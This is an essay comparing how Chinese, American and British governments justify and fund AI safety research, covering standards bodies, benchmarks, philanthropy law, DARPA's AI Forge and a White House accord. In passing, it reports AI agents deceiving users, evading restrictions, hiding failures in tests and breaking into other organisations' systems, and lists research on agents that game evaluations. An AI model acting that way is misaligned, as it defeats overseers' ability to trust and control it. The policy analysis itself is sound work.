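The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has its own research programme on safe and trustworthy AI. Its director, Zhou Bowen, introduced the "45-degree" idea at the World AI Conference in 2024, which is that safety should improve as fast as capability. The name refers to a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, where a 45-degree line represents equal gains in both.

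This is a rule of thumb, because safety and capability have no common unit. If the testers added ten easy questions to the safety exam, every model would move closer to the line without becoming any safer. Concordia AI has applied the idea by plotting capability and safety scores for 47 models from China and elsewhere. Labenz says Chinese models fall visibly below the line and that people in the Chinese field don't much dispute it, so the idea doesn't merely flatter Chinese developers.

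The law could also correct the bias that joint products create, because a laboratory that followed it would do more safety work as its models improved, whether or not the work paid for itself. But the law specifies the amount of safety, not the kind, so a developer could comply for years by making its content filter harder to bypass.

According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Zhou's laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 for monitoring and managing risks from the most advanced AI systems, along with test results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an updated report, names the AI-45° Law as its guide and proposes protections against both attackers and systems that get out of control. The laboratory has tested for cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, manipulation, scheming, self-replication, AI research without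 human control, and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory uses "red lines" and "yellow lines" to give early warning.

Zhou was also the senior author of the *R²AI* paper. Its opening paragraph cites "guaranteed safe AI", a Western research agenda led by David Dalrymple, a researcher based in Britain.

These projects are the best evidence against the prediction. A test for collusion between AI systems doesn't help with censorship and does very little to help sales. The laboratory calls AI safety a "global public good", and each funder has a reason to let others pay for such goods. The laboratory may gain some prestige, since a Chinese institute that publishes such work is listened to abroad. But companies could have gained the same prestige and mostly didn't. Zhipu (now Z.ai) promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish a framework for severe risks, and other Chinese developers joined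 the commitment later. Labenz found in July 2026 that none of them had published one yet.

But the laboratory accounts for only about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. It also builds its own AI models, so its safety researchers have to compete for resources with colleagues working to make those models more capable.

### What officials ask for

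On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, chaired by Zhou. This work was previously done by a group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies. Three of the four vice-chairs come from cybersecurity or policing bodies: the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The fourth is from CAICT.

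At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year:

| Priority for 2026 | Who would want it without any fear of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Classifying and grading the security of AI applications | Regulators |
| Assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is | Business customers |
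| Human-like interactive services | Parents and regulators |
| Agent safety | Companies that use agents |
| Guardrails | Regulators and developers |
| Data security and personal information | Users and companies |

The list closely matches the prediction. Some of these standards, particularly those on guardrails and agents, would help in a catastrophe, but none of the priorities depends on concern about one. The list has no separate item for the frontier risks Zhou mentioned.

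Standards influence research because developers tend to work on what gets measured. TC260's plans have been more ambitious than its finished standards. In January 2025 it published a blueprint for future AI safety standards, and ZDNet Korea reports that its plans cover loss of control and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. But the newsletter AI Safety in China found that the first national standards on AI security, completed a few months later, covered only current harms. A later TC260 report on agents proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI. If WG9 turns these proposals into requirements developers must test against, it will create demand for research on how people can interrupt an agent.

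Chinese law currently creates little demand for tests of dangerous AI abilities. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes an interview in which Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, says Chinese regulation does not require regular red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses). According to Zhang, it relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on their reporting to the government in time.

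Official interest in AI's weapons risks is also uneven. The State Council's November 2025 white paper on arms control warns about AI combined with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but its sections on biological and nuclear weapons don't mention dangers from AI. Concordia AI suggests the drafters may have wanted to highlight a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had just co-hosted. It notes that Chinese researchers had meanwhile published a method for making AI protein models safer, so some of them were ahead of official demand.

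In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina's expert forum on Xi's July speech, one contributor proposes watching whether signals like this speech lead to faster technical safety research or to tighter control of the industry. The 2026 priorities came before the speech, so the 2027 priorities will be the first fair test of its effect.

### Who pays

The most direct test of the prediction would be a breakdown, by subject, of grants from the science ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research in universities. Standards plans are weaker evidence because they show what officials want but not how much they will pay for it.

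ChinaTalk argues that a lack of funding holds back Chinese safety research more than ideology does. Its correspondent met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but could find almost no jobs. The largest institutions doing this research are state bodies or have state backing, and none of them focuses mainly on safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, also trains general-purpose models.

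In the West, much of the money for unusual safety research comes from philanthropists, whom ChinaTalk estimates give between $250 million and $600 million a year. China has 539 billionaires by *Forbes*'s count, and one or two of them could pay for a sizeable field. Two laws of 2016 make that difficult:

- The Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the Party's leadership. Most donations go to approved causes such as health and education.
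- The law on overseas charities requires foreign organisations to register or find an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the police authorities. One researcher found that many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home.

Charities in China received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave most of the American total.

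The joint-product argument applies differently to donors who care only about catastrophe, because they will fund oversight research without any private benefit. If American donors disappeared, the American field would probably shift towards work that companies and agencies want for themselves. So China might produce little oversight research even if its officials cared about catastrophe as much as American officials do. The Chinese state is still partly responsible, because it wrote the laws that keep independent donors out.

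One sign of change is an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, whose launch Labenz attended in July 2026. The hub plans to bring in researchers from abroad and pay for its own students to visit similar hubs in other countries. The organisers told Labenz that the money came from neither the government nor the university, and he guessed that it was philanthropic. If so, somebody has found a legal way to fund this work, though probably only with the help of an institution as well connected as Tsinghua.

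### How CAICT's tests changed

CAICT shows how a state body can take an interest in extreme risks, set them aside and then come back to them:

| Date | What CAICT planned or published |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A benchmark for content, resistance to attack and safety in applications |
| 2025 | Results on hallucination and on models that write code |
| February 2026 | A new benchmark that adds frontier risks, agents and sectors such as energy and finance |
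| Early 2026 | First results, on agents that run on a user's own device |

The 2025 work fits the prediction well. Hallucination and faulty code annoy customers, so developers have good reason to want them measured. All fifteen models in the hallucination tests invented facts more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI.

The coding tests covered misuse as well as quality. CAICT examined 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the output could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when testers used more advanced tricks, and resisted only 53.7% of the time when asked to rewrite code for malicious purposes. CAICT is a state think tank, and it published these poor results for three leading Chinese developers,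 so its tests were evidently not just meant to promote them.

CAICT's November 2025 report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they do relatively little harm but happen often. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most tasks, is a medium-to-low priority. CAICT accepts that the harm would be very severe but considers it unlikely in the near term.

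Ranking the risks by expected harm could reverse that order. To use invented numbers, if a data leak would do 1 unit of harm and has a 90% chance of happening this year, its expected harm is 0.9 units. If loss of control would do 10,000 units of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening this year, its expected harm is 10 units. CAICT could reply that nobody can estimate the probability of loss of control, and that a standards body can do little about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

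That is a good reason to delay detailed rules but a much worse one to delay research, because research on an immature technology takes years to produce anything a regulator could use. CAICT calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation, but few researchers will choose a medium-to-low priority when hallucination is also on the list.

The same report acknowledges that Chinese and foreign testers use similar methods but tend to focus on different things. Foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, and Chinese testers on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. This strongly supports the prediction, because the report comes from an institution that helps to write the tests.

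Eleven weeks after the report, CAICT released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The release does not by itself show that priorities had changed, because the testing programme for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the rest. In the first results, on-device agents rarely produced harmful content, which Chinese regulators have measured longest, but many could not reliably refuse an unsafe or malicious task.

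### Where safety is improving

Concordia AI also runs its own platform for testing AI models for catastrophic risks. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes it as the first such platform in China. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It tracked the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and loss of control. A second version of the platform, launched in July 2026, adds manipulation.

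In May 2026 Concordia AI announced that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. One would expect this from the joint-product argument, because a developer whose model helps a criminal faces bad publicity and perhaps regulatory scrutiny, while hardly any customers will ask whether the model would resist being switched off. In August Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, but some of the increase may come from a change in its method the month before.

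These results combine Chinese and foreign models, so they are poor evidence about Chinese policy. American companies face the same commercial incentives, and their plans for controlling extremely capable systems are still poor. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), no company scored above a C- on existential safety, the industry's weakest area, and most got a D or below.

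Chinese models are easier to misuse than American ones. Labenz reports that Concordia AI's scores and separate work by Adam Gleave at FAR.AI, an American safety organisation, rank developers in the same order. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to trick, Google's and xAI's are easier, and Chinese models are easier still. Labenz thinks most of the gap between the two countries would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were left out of the comparison.

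This fits the prediction poorly, because robustness is one of the subjects that should do well in China, where censors need filters that are hard to bypass. The explanation is probably that the content standard sets average pass rates, which a developer can meet without being able to stop a determined attacker.

Both countries have poor results on loss of control, so those results have a different cause. Evidence is growing that the danger is real in China too. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* mentions a Reuters report that Chinese AI agents had deceived users, evaded restrictions and hidden their failures in tests.

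### Other explanations for the pattern

Factors that have little to do with official priorities, such as a shortage of computing power, might influence what Chinese researchers study. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese industry that is building around limits on computing, from chips to open models. Anyone can test a chatbot for forbidden answers with a few rented processors, whereas experiments on the largest models need far more. But researchers can also study oversight with little computing power, by using a weak model to supervise a slightly stronger one. And a shortage would hold back any research that needed large training runs, including work to make commercial products more robust. It may therefore explain why there is less research overall, but not why researchers study one subject so much more than another.

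Academic fashion is the simplest explanation for the papers on deception and superalignment, which neither the CAC nor most customers had requested. China has almost no independent safety organisations, so professors and their students do much of the work, and they choose subjects that journals and foreign colleagues find interesting. Speakers at the Tsinghua launch credited American and British safety groups by name.

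Because the policy encourages some safety research, a paper on superalignment is weak evidence that researchers fear AI will cause human extinction. Labenz asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about their estimates of the chance of human extinction. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that.

A professor gets a publication out of a paper on deception, which counts as a private benefit in the joint-product argument even if the state would never have ordered the paper. The earlier version of that argument had a single funder choosing between projects, but a university system with thousands of professors will produce a wider range of research than that funder would have paid for.

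China's open-weight models make interpretability an obvious subject for a Chinese laboratory without much money. Researchers need a model's parameters to study its internal parts, and anyone can download those of DeepSeek or Qwen. Open release also creates a need for new kinds of safety research, because a developer cannot rely on a monitor that criminals can remove.

At an event around the 2026 World AI Conference, Labenz saw a Chinese team present a method for confining dangerous abilities to a few components of a mixture-of-experts model, so that the developer could switch off or remove those components. Labenz noticed that the method resembled recent work by Anthropic and the American company AE Studio. For a company that gives its models away, the method would serve both safety and development by lowering the risk of misuse and making it easier to keep releasing models.

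By making it easy to release open models, the state has indirectly encouraged research on their safety, giving researchers models to study and a reason to study them. It has done less to support the checks that should accompany these releases. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two law scholars at Tongji University, point out that China has no adequate system for assessing the risks of open models or tracking where they spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre that would sort models by capability and reach.

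Commercial demand is the hardest explanation to separate from the joint-product argument, because sales are one of the private benefits in that argument. Companies would have wanted secure agents regardless of what TC260 put on its list. ChinaTalk describes "safety-as-a-service" businesses that try to make safety profitable, so their work depends on what clients will buy. Demand for content security, by contrast, comes almost entirely from the state, since few customers would pay for a chatbot that avoids the subject of Taiwan.

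In October 2026 ByteDance's research unit, Seed, formed an Alignment and Preparedness team to study future risks and test current models. This was the strongest sign yet that commercial developers might fund the neglected work. According to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, Seed promised the team about as much computing power as the groups building its most advanced models. The state-backed newspaper The Paper called it the first such division at a leading Chinese AI laboratory. Seed was looking for ten researchers, so the team will be very small compared with the rest of ByteDance even if Seed keeps its promise.

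## How the Chinese reasoning compares with Western arguments

American and British officials also fund AI safety research partly because they want reliable weapons, marketable products and a lead over China. If they reason the same way as Chinese officials, the Chinese formula of equal emphasis is less distinctive than it looks, and some of the criticism of it also applies to the American and British governments.

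### The American case

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, made the best-known American version of the argument. The commissioners warned that if AI systems failed in unpredictable ways, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them, Congress would not fund them and the public would not support them. In their view, the armed forces needed safety research to use AI at all.

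The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, was already paying for such work. Its Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017, tried to build systems that could explain their outputs to users, and a later programme looked for defences against inputs designed to deceive a model. In 2026 DARPA asked for proposals on "high-assurance" AI that combines prediction with rule-based reasoning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* gives supply chains and medical decisions as example uses.

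The Trump administration took up the argument in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*. Officials admit there that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. They conclude that breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness would let the country use AI more fully in defence. They also want evaluations (structured tests of AI systems) to measure reliability in regulated industries and to help researchers bring new systems to market.

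Neither passage mentions catastrophe. The White House lists both topics under "Accelerate AI Innovation" and puts biosecurity and tests for national security risks under diplomacy and security. The law firm Steptoe notes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that the phrase "AI safety" never appears in the plan, although officials promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks".

A month earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body that measured how far DeepSeek's answers repeat the Party line. CAISI is part of the national standards institute, NIST (2025), which describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its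 work covers voluntary standards, dangerous AI abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and the spread of foreign AI systems.

ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reports that the department explained the change by complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Colville and Remler say much the same about China, though the department was presumably complaining about the previous American administration.

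### What DARPA asks universities to study

AI Forge is the research programme that the Action Plan called for. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and the renamed centre. In January 2026 the organisers met eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on a list of problems.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for universities, explains why the government has to fund some AI research. Defence needs AI that works in life-or-death situations and acts faster than people can supervise. Companies leave research on these problems "underfunded and under-explored" because it has no immediate commercial payoff. DARPA hopes to reduce the technical risk until companies are willing to invest too.

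Much of the list would interest somebody who worried only about catastrophe:

- tracing a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions
- sandboxes that assume the agent inside may have goals different from its operator's
- ways to correct or pause an agent while it is working
- tests that an agent cannot game by recognising that it is being tested
- groundwork for human control over "future, more capable AI systems"

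The last item is close to the oversight research in the earlier budget example, where that research scored only 1 for the funder's own benefit. A defence ministry could reasonably score it much higher, because the ministry plans to rely on very capable systems and needs them to obey. The example concluded that a funder who pays for oversight research must care about catastrophe, but this holds only for funders with no other use for the research.

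The programme's second list of challenges, on GovSignals, goes further by including control over AI systems that do research and development on their own, and ways to check scientific results beyond human expertise. Somebody also posted the programme's call to universities, *Announcing the Next Phase of AI Forge*, on LessWrong, a forum popular with researchers who worry about catastrophic risk.

A copy of GovSignals' *About AI Forge* from 26 August 2026 shows 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. At that point, AI Forge's list of problems was evidence of what American officials wanted, much as TC260's priorities are evidence of what Chinese officials want, but it did not yet show how much the Americans would spend.

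### Britain's security institute and assurance industry

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In its headline, his department promised to tackle AI security risks "to unleash growth". The old and new names would both normally be 人工智能安全研究所 in Chinese, so the change would be hard to convey in translation.

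China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the international relations graduate Yaqi Li, treats such name changes as a real shift. Li argues that "safety" implies a danger everyone shares, while "security" implies an advantage to protect. He notes that the international network of AI safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. His reading fits Washington better than London, where the institute kept studying whether advanced models could escape human control. An English name is therefore weak evidence of an institute's priorities, for the same reason that the word *anquan* is weak evidence of priorities in Chinese policy.

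Britain's economic argument is unusual because it treats safety work as an industry. AI assurance companies test, audit and certify other companies' AI. In November 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 firms selling these services, estimated that they contributed about £1 billion a year to the economy, and thought this could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. Officials reason that companies adopt AI when someone credible has checked it, and that British firms could sell those checks at home and abroad.

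This makes the link between trust and adoption more concrete than Xi's speeches do, because it identifies who pays for the trust and what they get. But it has the same limit, since a bank has little reason to pay to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

### What changed in 2026

The American government returned to AI safety in 2026 without passing a law. In June, apparently in response to the hacking abilities of new models, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September, he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed disclosures of incidents by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, according to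 Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

The companies agreed to four layers of control: technical controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signers promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, to stop them from hacking other systems, and to develop the technology safely "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". They add that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. The White House had avoided the phrase "AI safety" fourteen months earlier, but its accord named control failures directly and made the same appeal to trust that Chinese officials make.

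The accord is much weaker than it sounds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. A company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes almost the same job as before. A Chinese analyst who took "super intelligence" literally would think that an American agency was testing machines more intelligent than people. The word *anquan* causes the same sort of error among Western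 readers of Chinese policy.

The centre is in poor shape. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found on 8 November that it had no permanent head and that its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

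The centre has not been quite as silent as reported. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked on 24 November for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much AI adds to what a person could already do. But a guide to testing methods does not give the public any particular model's results.

### Which benefits come with safety

Most steps in the official Chinese argument have an American counterpart. Several are in the parts of the Action Plan that CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces with comments from its researchers:

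| Chinese argument | American counterpart |
|---|---|
| People adopt AI that they trust | The White House blames slow adoption partly on distrust |
| A strong industry provides the means for security | It expects the largest AI "ecosystem" to bring economic and military benefits |
| A serious failure would turn people against AI | Janet Egan of CNAS warns that one large incident could stall innovation, as accidents did for nuclear power |
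| Dependence on foreign AI is dangerous | The White House wants AI infrastructure at home to run on American products |

Egan gives her own view, while the other sources are official. The main benefit in the Chinese arguments that is missing from the American list is the security of the ruling party.

But the American government also attaches political conditions to AI. The Action Plan proposes that federal agencies contract only with developers whose language models are "free from top-down ideological bias". It also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to AI risks. Caleb Withers of CNAS warns that judgments of ideological bias can be subjective, and that the constitutional protection of free speech may complicate the contracting rule.

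An American company that failed this condition would lose only its government sales, while a Chinese company that failed the content tests could not legally offer its chatbot to the public. American voters can also remove the administration that wrote the condition, whereas the Chinese tests protect the Party from being removed in this way.

### A research budget or a political order

The American argument is mostly used to justify specific spending. DARPA wants money for sandboxes, and the White House wants a hackathon in which academics test AI systems. DARPA states the benefit as a hypothesis, that early research on interpretability, control and robustness can help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. If agencies adopted AI just as slowly after five years of such research, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, and Congress would have a reason to cut the programme or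 find a better argument for it.

"Equal emphasis on development and security", by contrast, applies to everything the Party governs. No single result could refute it, because leaders can say that fast growth contributes to security or that slow growth was necessary to protect it.

The contrast is weaker if we compare documents of the same type. The Action Plan opens with a race for "global dominance". That is also a view of how the country should be run, and no experiment could refute it either. China's TC260 work plan is as practical as anything from DARPA. The remaining difference is that American researchers can reject the talk of dominance and still apply to AI Forge with a proposal on sandboxes, while a Chinese research institute operates under the Party's leadership whatever it studies.

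### Whether the benefits always coincide

A safety measure's total benefits can exceed its total costs even when the last part of it costs more than it adds. As an invented example, suppose a developer can test a model for up to four months, at a cost of 4 per month.

| Month | Gain to the developer | Reduction in catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

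Four months of testing gain the developer 17 at a cost of 16, so a politician could truthfully say that thorough testing is good for business. But the developer does better by stopping after two months, which gain 14 at a cost of 8 but forgo 7 of the 9 points of risk reduction. The third month is worth its cost only to a funder whose weight on catastrophic risk, *w*, is above two thirds (2 + 3*w* > 4), and the fourth only if *w* is above three quarters.

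DARPA argues that companies neglect some research and that the government should pay for it, which implies that the benefits coincide only up to a point. Chinese leaders seldom say where that point is. Xi came closest when he said that faster progress requires prompter protection.

Western politicians blur the same distinction. The British headline about growth and the American promise of trust both imply that safety requires no trade-offs. DARPA also protects its main purpose by seeking a sandbox that contains an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness". So research agencies tend to be more candid than politicians about when safety's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. That seems true in China as well, where Zheng Nanning warned of a conflict between speed and oversight.

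### Who may object

Chinese experts can criticise AI policy sharply. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in a long essay published in late 2025 that the existing rules were fragmented and badly enforced. Concordia AI reports that he rejected developing first and regulating later. He also proposed giving the State Council the power, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or use of AI systems that threaten human survival. This is stronger than any measure in the White House accord.

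Zhou also wants an AI law to stop the technology from inappropriately expanding the power of both public and private bodies. This is close to the sceptics' worry about the state. But his main remedy gives the central government more authority, and he does not ask who could stop that government if it were the source of the danger.

American critics can ask that question openly. Associated Press quotes a policy expert who wants independent technical staff to run the testing, and other critics who fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. In August, members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. But there is pressure in the United States too. Two former officials would speak only anonymously, to protect current staff from repercussions. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House regards anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead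 of "Super Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", although Arnold & Porter found no penalty for using the first term.

The difference matters for safety because outsiders are more likely to report dangers that a government itself causes. A Chinese engineer could probably publish a paper on a model that deceives its users, but publishing one that argues the CAC's content rules had made the model less secure would be far riskier.

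### Who hears about failures

The two governments ask for similar reports but differ on who should receive them. In October 2026, American agencies issued voluntary guidance for companies that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance asks companies to obey existing reporting laws, share incidents and near-misses with two government centres, and tell the public as early as feasible "where appropriate". TC260's emergency guide asks companies to report serious incidents to regulators.

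The best American disclosures came from the companies, which have admitted that their own agents broke into other organisations' systems. These admissions hurt their reputations and gave foreign critics material. No leading Chinese developer is known to have published a comparable account of a breakout by its own agents. Chinese agents may have caused fewer such incidents, but outsiders cannot check that while developers publish so few test results.

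American openness about AI safety isn't guaranteed either, because the federal commitments are voluntary and the government's own testers now say little publicly. A company that fears regulation more than bad publicity could stop disclosing safety information next year.

### Weapons

Armies have the most direct reason to want reliable AI. An army whose drone mistakes its own soldiers for the enemy suffers immediately, whereas a company may never face consequences for the harm its model does to strangers. The Chinese and American arguments should therefore be most alike in military research.

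China's public position has been fairly stable. A paper it submitted to a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021 asked countries to keep weapon systems under human control, to make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, and not to seek absolute military advantage. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 repeats much of this. According to Concordia AI, it calls for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications", quality control, ways of responding to risks, and measures against the spread of dangerous technology. It also restates China's commitment to avoid an AI arms race.

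Chinese military specialists raise more practical worries. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI. The writers complained about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing, and doubted whether commanders could trust systems that nobody could explain. Most of these concerns resemble those in the American military. A recent Marine Corps field manual warns about relying on generative AI even when the stakes are low, according to Breaking Defense.

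The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, calls for realistic testing, design that reduces the chance of unintended attacks, and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. China has published no equivalent directive, so outsiders cannot tell whether what China calls "human control" means a person who approves each attack, a person who can call it off, or a commander who gave a general order beforehand.

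Both governments also want to adopt military AI quickly. The White House says that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI to keep their lead, while ensuring that they use it securely and reliably. China's armed forces want AI for the same reason. Each side has reason to test its weapons properly but also to field them before the other does, and its public statements do not show which motive is stronger.

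Regime security affects the comparison in one respect, through the Party's control of the army. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Party, and its first duty is to obey the Party. An AI system that acted outside its orders would be an engineering failure in China or the United States, but in China it would also breach the Party's absolute leadership over the army. This could make Chinese commanders more cautious about autonomy than American commanders. It could equally lead them to accept an unsafe system that reports faithfully to the central leadership. Nothing published settles which effect is stronger.

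There is very little public evidence on any of this. Governments write white papers partly for foreign readers, journal articles give the views of individual officers and academics, and neither army publishes the results of its most sensitive tests. The American record looks fuller partly because DARPA recruits universities in public. Comparing what the two countries have released therefore mostly shows how secretive each one is, and gives little idea of whose weapons are safer.

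### The same reasoning with different benefits

There is a strong case that Chinese and Western arguments are similar on research. Both governments favour safety work that also brings them other benefits, and say little about safety work that doesn't. Both describe a domestic industry as a form of protection. Graylin and colleagues report that a leading AI safety researcher joked at the 2026 World AI Conference that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

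On this view, regime security is one more private benefit in the joint-product model. Both states gain growth and defence, to which China adds regime security and the United States adds technological dominance. The model then explains both governments' budgets without assuming that either is uniquely cynical.

People close to Chinese regulators told Graylin and colleagues that in practice "safety" means security and information control. Graylin and colleagues also found that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance duty rather than a research priority of their own. Western companies also do more of what others require or reward, so this too could be a difference in rules rather than reasoning.

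### A benefit that nothing can outweigh

Defenders of the opposite conclusion can accept all this and still say that regime security works differently. A government can trade some growth or defence for other benefits, but the Party might refuse any safety measure that reduced its control, however large the gain in safety.

The earlier formula, V = b + w × r, can show how trading one aim against another differs from a veto. Suppose that independent inspectors could publish every serious AI failure in China. In invented scores, their inspections would reduce risk by 8 (*r* = 8) and do the Party 5 points of political damage (*b* = −5). At *w* = 0.5, the value is −5 + 4 = −1, and the Party refuses. If AI became more dangerous and the same inspections reduced risk by 20, the value would rise to −5 + 10 = 5. A Party that weighs political damage against safety would then accept, but one that treats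 such damage as grounds for a veto would still refuse.

A single refusal is weak evidence, because a government with a low *w* and a government with a veto behave alike while the danger is small. It is more useful to see whether the answer changes as the danger grows.

Several people whom Graylin and colleagues met in China argued that if the United States really put safety first, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because laboratories short of it test their models less thoroughly. The argument is self-serving, and more chips would also help those laboratories build more dangerous models. But if no safety benefit could ever persuade American officials to give up part of their lead, then they also let national interest override safety.

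### What would tell them apart

A government shows concern about catastrophe most clearly when it funds work that brings it little other benefit. Of the three governments, Britain provides the best example. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute and several partners announced a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research, open to researchers in other countries. Britain gains some prestige and expertise from the fund but cannot keep the results for itself. AI Forge is weaker evidence of such concern because the military wants the results for its own systems.

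China's nearest equivalent is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's research on collusion and self-replication. But even large state grants for such work would not rule out a veto, because most alignment research does not require the Party to give up any political control.

Testing for a veto requires cases in which safety and political control conflict. CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects could become such a case. If researchers showed that political training was the cause, and the CAC relaxed that training to make the code safer, the Party would be giving up some control for safety. If the CAC suppressed the finding, the case for a difference in kind would be much stronger.

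International inspection would be another test. Graylin and colleagues heard unprompted support in Shanghai for a common standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the United Nations. A government gives up little by endorsing a standard. But if foreign inspectors could examine a leading model and publish their findings, the Party would lose some control over information and the United States would lose some of its secrets. Either government's refusal would therefore be informative if the other had already agreed.
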